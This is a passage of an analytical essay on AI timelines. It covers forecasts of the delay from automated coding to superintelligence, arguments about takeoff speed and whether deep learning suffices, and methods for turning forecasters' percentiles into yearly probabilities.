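Combining these figures with Lifland's forecast for AC at the time gives a very wide range for ASI. AC had a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2032, and ASI had a 30% chance of following within a year, so ASI had at least a 15% chance of arriving by mid-2033. But the chance that AC had arrived did not reach 90% until 2085, and ASI is very unlikely to come before AI can do all the coding, so the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for ASI covered more than fifty years. Lifland's dates for AC have since moved much earlier.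 Most of the width comes from uncertainty about when AC arrives, but the delay adds to it, with a 40% chance of lasting more than three years.

Kokotajlo trusted the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of the date of AC, because so few people have studied what happens after full automation. He moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He expected little evidence that would settle the question to appear during 2026, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the value of any parameter.

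In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If AI reaches expert taste before it can do all the coding, much of the progress needed to get from AC to SAR will already have been made when AC arrives. Lifland's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves rose by only about a tenth in response. A small change seems reasonable, because AI's taste is probably best in research with quickly checkable answers.

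Halstead made two corrections to the model's delay from AC to TED-AI. To allow for automated chip production, he capped the delay in each simulation at two years, five years or ten years, or left it uncapped, with all four options equally likely. To allow for research steps that AI cannot do in parallel, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum delay of six months. The first correction shortens many long delays and the second lengthens some very short ones, so the delay is less uncertain than in the model.

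### What other forecasters assume

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) gives separate estimates of the delay from AGI to two kinds of superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The first kind of superintelligence is AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though a different AI may lead in each field. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives less than one year after AGI, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten.

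The second delay ends with an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. The same three probabilities correspond to delays of two, ten and fifty years. ASI as the AI Futures Project defines it probably falls between the endpoints of the two delays, since it has to be much better than the best humans but doesn't have to transform technology at any particular speed.

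Alexander argues for a short delay mainly on the grounds that AI has gone from below a child's level to expert level within a few years in many domains, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in a few years. The argument is weaker for fields without a clear winner. Alexander himself points out that human-made training data help less above the human level, and that an AI with very uneven skills may need to be far ahead in some of them before it can beat experts overall. For the century of technology, he adds that new tools usually have to spread before people can build on them.

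Before deep learning took over the field, experts expected much longer delays. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of about 550 people answered. It asked them to suppose that AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate the chance that it would go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years of that point and 75% within thirty. The means were 19% and 62%.

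The 75% is high largely because of the 72 respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose median was 90%. The other three groups had medians between 50% and 60%. Among the most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% within two years and 50% within thirty.

These forecasts are easier to compare as yearly hazards.

| Forecast | Delay starts with | Hazard at first | Hazard later |
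|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | 30% (year 1) | 24% (years 2–3) |
| Alexander, smarter than top geniuses | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% (year 1) | 13% (years 2–4), 11% (years 5–10) |
| Alexander, a century of technology in a year | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 13% (years 1–2) | 5% (years 3–10), 2% (years 11–50) |
| Survey medians, 2012–2013 | AI able to do most professions | 5% (years 1–2) | 5% (years 3–30) |

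Alexander's hazards fall steeply because each year without superintelligence is evidence that the feedback loop is weak. Both survey medians instead fit a constant hazard of about 5% a year. The medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one respondent, but they don't suggest that the typical expert expected AI research to accelerate suddenly after human-level AI.

The starting points explain some of the remaining differences. AC automates only coding, so Lifland's delay includes more AI progress than Alexander's, yet Lifland gave superintelligence a higher chance of arriving within three years.

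### What could lengthen the delay

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption, and that returns to research diminish because good ideas become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad's work and add that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before a singularity and turns the curve into an S shape. World population is an example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population data. The curve fitted the past well but wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

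The growth law already allows for diminishing returns through β, so the dispute is about whether λ is larger than β and stays larger. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. But the delay can be short even if acceleration ends early. If e is 0.39 for the first five doublings and then drops to zero, the nine doublings take about 19 months instead of 17, because each doubling takes only five weeks by then. Thorstad's objection is much stronger if returns are already too low when AI takes over the research. With e at −0.39 from the start, the same nine doublings take more than twelve years.

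Capability may also rise slowly with software quality. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability rises at a constant rate when effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate. If e is positive, capability still accelerates, because each tenfold increase takes less time than the one before. The acceleration would disappear only if the multiple required grew with each step by enough to cancel the faster growth in effective compute.

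**Retraining.** A better algorithm makes the AI researchers better only after someone trains a new model with it. Li and colleagues proved that any fixed retraining delay, however short, prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time. But A can still grow very quickly. With a three-month delay and the same r of about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes ten thousandfold after 6.4 months and a hundred millionfold after another 6.4. Retraining therefore makes a takeoff of a few weeks unlikely, but one of a year or two remains possible. Retraining also slowed takeoff only somewhat in the AI Futures Project's model.

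A shortage of chips for experiments is a more serious obstacle, because the growth law assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Li and colleagues calculated how much of the AI workforce a company would have to divert to other work to stop the explosion. Diverting a constant share only delays it. If that share is half, the process takes about 2.6 times as long. But if the share rises to 47% when software quality has grown tenfold and to 85% when it has grown a thousandfold, growth becomes merely exponential. The same calculation applies if AI researchers are idle while they wait for experiments, and shares of that size don't seem far-fetched when the workforce grows a thousandfold and the number of chips hardly changes.

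METR's simpler model supports this worry. It uses a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for λ, which makes e negative unless β is also far below the 1.01 that Chan and colleagues used.

The AI Futures Project replies that labour can partly replace experiments. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, and a company with plenty of AI labour can choose problems that need fewer experiments. The size of this effect is unknown. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast, because nobody has observed research with far more talent than computing power. He thinks progress in that situation could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

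**Hardware.** More chips would relieve the shortage, but a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. Even if AI halved that time, new factories would come too late to affect a one-year delay. They matter more if software progress has stalled and ASI would otherwise be five or ten years away. Halstead thinks automated chip research and production would make it quite unlikely that getting from AC to TED-AI takes more than five years.

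## If deep learning may not be enough

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that deep learning reaches superintelligence (ASI) sooner or later, so that only the date is uncertain. Many researchers doubt that it will. Someone who says that deep learning "won't get there" may be rejecting any of three claims:

- Deep learning will reach ASI by a certain date.
- Deep learning would reach ASI eventually, if people kept working on it.
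- Deep learning will reach ASI before any other method does.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If deep learning needs another fifty years and a rival method needs twenty, deep learning would succeed eventually, but not first. A forecast that assumes deep learning remains the paradigm depends on the claims about the date and about eventual success. Whether a rival succeeds first matters only for a forecast that allows any method.

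### What a ceiling does to the curve

Suppose there is a 40% chance that deep learning has a ceiling below ASI that no amount of spending can overcome. In the other 60% of cases, ASI has a hazard of 15% a year, meaning a 15% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The overall hazard for the first year is then 0.6 × 0.15, or 9%.

A year without ASI is more likely if there is a ceiling, so each such year is evidence for one. After n years without ASI, the chance that deep learning suffices is

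0.6 × 0.85ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.85ⁿ + 0.4),

and the hazard for the next year is 15% of that.

| Years without ASI | Chance that deep learning suffices | Hazard for the next year | Chance, judged at the start, that ASI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 9.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 10 | 23% | 3.4% | 48% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.8% | 58% |

Uncertainty about a constant hazard always makes it fall, but here it falls towards zero, because zero is one of the possible values.

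A 40% chance of a ceiling reduces each yearly probability judged at the start to 60% of what it would otherwise be, so the curve becomes lower but keeps its shape, and the most likely year stays the same. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, moves from the fifth year to the twelfth. If the chance that deep learning suffices were 50% or less, the forecast would have no median.

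People who expect fast success should also lose confidence faster when it doesn't come. If the hazard without a ceiling were 15% a year, ten years of failure would lower the chance that deep learning suffices from 60% to 23%. If the hazard were 5%, the chance would fall only to 47%. Failures after a compute slowdown would likewise be weaker evidence of a ceiling, because success is less likely in a year when computing power hardly grows than in a year when it quadruples, even if deep learning suffices.

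### Adding a second route

If another method could also produce ASI, the total hazard is one minus the chance that both routes fail during the year:

h(total) = 1 − (1 − h(deep learning)) × (1 − h(new paradigm)).

Multiplying this out gives the sum of the two hazards minus their product. The product is small when both hazards are small, so the total hazard is roughly the sum.

Suppose the hazard from a new paradigm is 1% a year for the first five years, while its inventors are still working on toy problems, and then 5% a year. The hazard from deep learning is the same as before.

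| Year | Hazard from deep learning | Hazard from a new paradigm | Total hazard | Yearly probability, deep learning only | Yearly probability, both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 1% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 5% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 5% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 21 | 0.8% | 5% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Removing the second route reduces the probability of ASI in the first year by about a tenth, and in the twenty-first year by more than two-thirds. If ASI still hasn't arrived after twenty years, deep learning has probably reached its limit, and nearly all the remaining chance of ASI comes from other approaches. The chance of ASI within twenty years is 81% with both routes and 58% with deep learning alone. The chance with deep learning alone never exceeds 60%, however long the period.

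In the same example, the probability that deep learning will "get there" depends on what the phrase means. The chance that it produces superintelligence within five years is 33%, the chance that it ever would is 60%, and the chance that it does so before the new paradigm arrives is about 52%.

The table treats the two routes as independent, which they probably aren't. AI built with deep learning may help researchers find a replacement for deep learning. Companies may also neglect other methods while deep learning keeps improving and turn to them once it stops. The hazard from a new paradigm could then jump when the hazard from deep learning falls sharply. Both effects would widen the gap between the two forecasts in the later years.

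### Language models or deep learning as a whole

Much of the published doubt is about language models, which are only one product of deep learning. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) contrasts two prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. If language models stall, the estimated probability of superintelligence from deep learning should fall much less on LeCun's view than on Marcus's.

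People also confuse predicting a better architecture with saying that AGI needs one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would bet that there is another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that AGI requires such an architecture. A commenter on Marcus's site who had watched the whole interview objected that Altman doesn't say that. Even if AGI did require a new architecture of this kind, that architecture would probably still count as deep learning, because gradient descent trains both LSTMs and transformers.

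### The case for a brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach ASI, even with more kinds of data, reinforcement learning or better software around them. His example of what they lack is the ability to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

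Byrnes's main evidence that something better exists is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it let humans invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so AI researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful learning method.

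He contrasts this with imitation. Language models get most of their ability from predicting human text, which makes them capable quickly but, he argues, naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Reaching human level would be hard, but whatever got it that far would also take it beyond that level with little extra work.

Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, and that ASI will follow within two years of the paradigm starting to look relevant to AGI, perhaps within the same week. He guesses that getting from that point to ASI will take at most 30 person-years of research, and that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. If "probably" means 80%, and that probability is spread evenly, each year from mid-2030 to mid-2050 gets 4%, none of it from language models.

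How much of that 4% belongs in a deep-learning forecast depends on the new method. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, for which today's relation between computation and performance wouldn't hold. But he also compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero used a neural network trained by gradient descent, and a brain-like system trained that way would still be deep learning.

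Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm may appear but doubts that it would arrive so suddenly. In his reply to Byrnes, he argues that researchers will build weak versions first, combine them with language models and run them on huge clusters. He expects someone to automate much of AI research on far more hardware more than a year before anyone can train an ASI on a gaming card. He also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm would speed up the existing trend and be visible before ASI arrived.

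### How many ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the brain's algorithm being simple. In a written debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that a very capable mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, with detailed feedback on how well each design worked over a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans have found few of these ideas, and that AI's abilities so far are weak evidence that it contains the rest.

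Benson-Tilsen thinks ideas are missing because AI does poorly on truly novel tasks, needs far more data than people do, and achieves much less than a human with the same knowledge and skills would. He says children mostly form the concept of a chair themselves and then attach the word to it, whereas language models take over concepts that people have already formed. He argues only that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely, and gives no probability curve. If AGI does need many separate ideas, the hazard should start low and rise as researchers find them, as in Davidson's version that requires several achievements.

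Demski replies that developers have already twice raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what humans can write down in quantity. In 2022, developers added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what humans can recognize as good. In 2024, they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so for those problems the model no longer depends on human judgement.

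An audience member compared this to whack-a-mole, in which each solved problem reveals another, so that confidence in ASI would require a theory covering all of them. Demski answered that researchers can keep trying until they succeed, and that they don't have to remove every weakness themselves if AI becomes good enough at AI research to help with the rest. On the need for data, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which transformers with modified architectures reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, after training on about as much text as a child encounters.

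The debate also shows how weakly the evidence constrained opinions in 2025. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. But Demski admitted that his median date for superintelligence depended on whom he had last spoken to. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo.

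### Which route comes first

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that developers will have built it basically by scaling up language models, including with reinforcement learning. He called the estimate poorly considered and said he could hardly imagine it going above 90% or below 30%. He put the chance of reaching ASI in the same way at only about 30%, and was even less sure of that figure. A lower figure for ASI makes sense if language models automate AI research and then devise something that replaces them.

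The 65% is the chance that AGI comes from language models if it arrives before 2035, not the overall chance that language models suffice. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by then, language models account for 52 percentage points and other routes for 28. Language models are more likely to hit a ceiling in futures without AGI by 2035, which would make the overall chance that they suffice lower than 65%. But in some of the futures where another route got there first, language models might have succeeded a few years later, which would raise it. Some of those other routes are also forms of deep learning, so a forecast that assumes deep learning remains the paradigm still includes part of the 28 points.

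Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't buy much time. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years so far has a 50% chance of lasting another a years. In the form he uses, the chance of no new breakthrough within the next t years is

a / (a + t).

Nine years after the transformer, an equally important advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Counting from 2010, Alexander's date for modern deep learning, an advance as important as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and a 50% chance within sixteen. He thinks the true waits are probably shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will soon add to it.

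The formula is almost Laplace's rule applied only to the time since the last success, and it shares the weakness that the answer depends on what counts as a success. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If that counts as a paradigm, the chance of another one within a year is one in three instead of one in ten. Another assumption is that the next paradigm will be enough for ASI. If it has only a 50% chance of being enough, the hazard from new paradigms starts at about 5% a year, the same figure as in the example above.

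Alexander also argues that a new approach, once discovered, could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He expects companies to ignore alternatives for as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would try existing proposals, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume where language models had stopped. He concludes that extrapolating from language models may be the best forecast even if they never reach AGI.

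That conclusion is about AI in general, so it gives no reason to raise a forecast that assumes deep learning, unless the new paradigm is itself a kind of deep learning. A forecaster who agrees with both Alexander and Byrnes should expect ASI fairly soon but assign almost none of that probability to language models.

### What the proofs of 2026 settle

In 2025, Demski reported that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof typically assumed the theorem. Newer versions made the same kind of mistake, but it was harder to spot. He thought training had made the models too inclined to give pleasing answers, but he took seriously the possibility that they could only produce variations on their training text.

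On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of primes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

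It was one of several such results. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. On 3 December, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem.

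Few people expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before had asked whether one was still several years away. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected one in 2035.

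AI can therefore produce valid proofs of important new theorems, so it isn't limited to what humans already know in mathematics. The claim about imitation may still hold for models that only imitate text, but developers stopped relying on imitation alone some time ago. Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. His prediction extends beyond mathematics, but it doesn't cover work whose quality nobody can check quickly, such as running a company for years.

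The proof is much less informative about new concepts. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until mathematicians understand the argument, they can't tell whether it contains an original idea of the kind Benson-Tilsen has in mind or an immense combination of known ones. It is also hard to separate the human contribution from Claude's. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his own part was larger earlier on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says of the month's results in general that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

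In 2025, Byrnes had himself used the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple core of intelligence could exist without anyone having found it. He pointed out that nobody had proved the hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that even billions of dollars might not have been enough. The analogy now counts partly against his expectation that language models will be no more than useful tools in the search for the next paradigm, comparable to a programming library or a search engine. A system that can finish a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years might contribute much more, at least where an experiment can quickly show whether a new learning algorithm works.

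How much the proofs should change a sceptic's forecast depends on what the sceptic had predicted. Suppose someone gives deep learning a 60% chance of sufficing, and thinks such proofs were twice as likely to appear by now if it suffices as if it doesn't. The odds that it suffices go from 3:2 to 3:1, or a 75% chance, and the hazard for the next year in the ceiling example rises from 9% to about 11%. Someone who always expected language models to excel at checkable problems and fail elsewhere should change their forecast little.

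Sceptics have announced limits too early before. Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the press reported another slowdown in late 2024 (Lovely, 2026, *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*). This is a good reason to distrust claims that a limit is close, but a weaker reason to think there is no limit, since a method with a high limit would also have outlasted these early predictions.

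### Learning on the job

The most disputed remaining limit is continual learning. In January 2026, deployed models still learned nothing from their conversations with users, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* attributes AI's limited economic value outside coding to missing abilities. He argues that slow adoption by companies can't fully explain it, because an AI with human abilities would find useful work almost at once, as skilled immigrants do. He still expected "actual AGI" within a decade or two.

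Researchers at Anthropic have been more optimistic about continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

Whether that prediction comes true depends on what counts as learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that written notes, summaries of earlier work and a long context window (the text a model can take into account at once) can be enough for a model. On this view, ordinary improvements should make such memory quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The essay also describes a failure of this kind of memory, in which Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple because the note was at the start of its context, while Claude ignored it.

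Byrnes argues that notes can't substitute for changing the network's parameters. In his thought experiment, developers train a language model on text without any trace of linear algebra, then give it the textbooks to read. He predicts that it could never build on them. Linear algebra consists of concepts that depend on one another, and the model would have to work them out again for every word it writes, within a fixed number of processing steps. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a chapter that meant nothing to her in the first week is clear by the fourth.

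The main reply is that the number of steps is fixed only for each word. A model can write an explanation that suits its own way of processing text, then read it back and build on it. Reinforcement learning could make it better at this. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text.

A negative result would not necessarily rule out ASI from deep learning, because developers could still fine-tune the model frequently, as Kokotajlo suggested. AI research may also need little of this ability, since models already learn the relevant mathematics and programming during training.

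## What forecasters say, and how to read yearly probabilities from it

Few forecasters publish a probability for each year. Most give one to three percentiles, which are dates by which they think the event has, say, a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Getting yearly probabilities requires drawing a curve through those points, and readers can easily mistake details of the curve for the forecaster's views.

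### Drawing a curve through the percentiles

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

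Those three dates are conditional, so their percentages have to be multiplied by 0.8. This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by the end of 2099. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Without the multiplication, the yearly probabilities would be a quarter too high and the median would be 2050 instead of about 2058.

The simplest curve joins neighboring points with straight lines, which spreads the probability evenly over the years between them. The 20% between 2039 and 2050 covers eleven years, so each year gets 1.8%.

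A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The cumulative probability after a wait of t years is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ),

where m is the median wait, σ measures the spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If we count from the start of May 2026, a median wait of 31.5 years and a spread of 1 reproduce all four points to within one percentage point.

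| Year | Straight lines | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 2028 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 2035 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2045 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2060 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 2080 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The two curves differ by a factor of nine for 2027, but from 2040 on they never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points in any year, because the experts' answers fix the total for each stretch of years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 6.8% with straight lines and 2.8% with the lognormal, but the experts gave neither figure. They said only that there is about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, and putting that whole 20% on 2030 would also fit their answers. The lognormal makes AGI in the next year or two look almost impossible only because every lognormal curve starts at zero and rises gradually.

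The good fit was also partly luck. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after March 2026, with a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. A lognormal fitted to the 3-year point and the median gives only a 2.5% chance of a wait longer than 100 years, compared with Ord's 10%. One fitted to the median and the 100-year point gives a 20% chance of arrival in the first three years, twice Ord's figure. It is therefore safer to use Ord's numbers directly. He also gives about a one in five chance within five years, so the average yearly probability is 3.3% for the first three years, 5% for the next two, 4.3% for the seven after that, and 0.5% for the next 88.

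Fitting a curve to a person's answers can badly distort them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined a 2023 survey in which each AI researcher gave three points. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Like the lognormal, it has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but usually not a third. One researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast for the whole survey hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

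### Current forecasts

The table gives forecasts from 2026 by people and groups outside the AI Futures Project. The last column is the average yearly probability up to the median, or up to the date given if there is no median. The panel's figure accounts for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 | 65%, nearly all in 2027 |
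| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AGI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years, with no probability | – |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 50% by February 2028 | 25% |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | "General AI" | 50% by July 2033 | 7% |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI, which could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2126 | 4% |
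| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 | 1.8% |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if before 2100 | 1.6% |

Legg's figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, which describes it as provisional. Reading a yearly probability from it requires no curve, because the forecast covers little more than one calendar year. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, made his forecast in an interview reported in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The figures for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026).

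These forecasts count AI built by any method and don't assume that deep learning remains the paradigm. They are therefore upper limits for deep learning alone, and the later years need the largest reduction. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that one open question is whether further progress needs only many small improvements or also rare creative ideas on the scale of neural networks. Some of his probability for the 2040s and later therefore belongs to futures in which today's approach was not enough.

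Most of these forecasts are also for something less than superintelligence. Ord's milestone is the closest, and he describes it as "somewhere towards superintelligence". The panel gave no date for superintelligence, but it rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the top level, where AI's impact is comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. If that level stands in for superintelligence, the experts' figure works out to less than 1% a year. At the other extreme, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

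### Why the groups are so far apart

The milestones explain part of the difference. Metaculus's weakly general AI has to pass four tests:

- a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, at the 75th percentile
- the video game Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play.

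A commenter on Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, objected that a developer could fine-tune one network on exactly these tasks without producing anything general. Colbourn replied that the rules require a single unified system, which in practice would be able to do many other things. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the rules forbid joining separate systems but not training one system for the test.

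The panel's definition of AGI is far more demanding. A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has.

Still, definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years, and most of it comes from disagreement about the speed of progress. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. By full AGI, he means the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, long before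 the panel's median.

Policy probably matters less. The forecasts in the table include any deliberate slowdown the forecasters expect, while those of Lifland and colleagues do not. But the Swift Centre's estimates of such slowdowns moved the medians by less than a year, so policy can explain a gap of decades only if the panel expects far longer delays.

Who answers makes a larger difference. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from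 disagreement between experts. If the two halves simply add, a curve for the whole group is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical member's. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings of AI company leaders.

So far, the company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

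The panel's latest forecasts are also starting to look outdated. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

This is a good reason to give less weight to the panel's low probabilities for the next few years, but it is weaker evidence against the panel's median of 2050. Todd's comparison mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, and he notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. To count as AGI for the panel, a system has to do well in every office occupation, where evidence of this kind is scarcer.

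### What the wording of the question does

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much an answer can depend on the question. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI will reach human level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment built into the survey is still useful.

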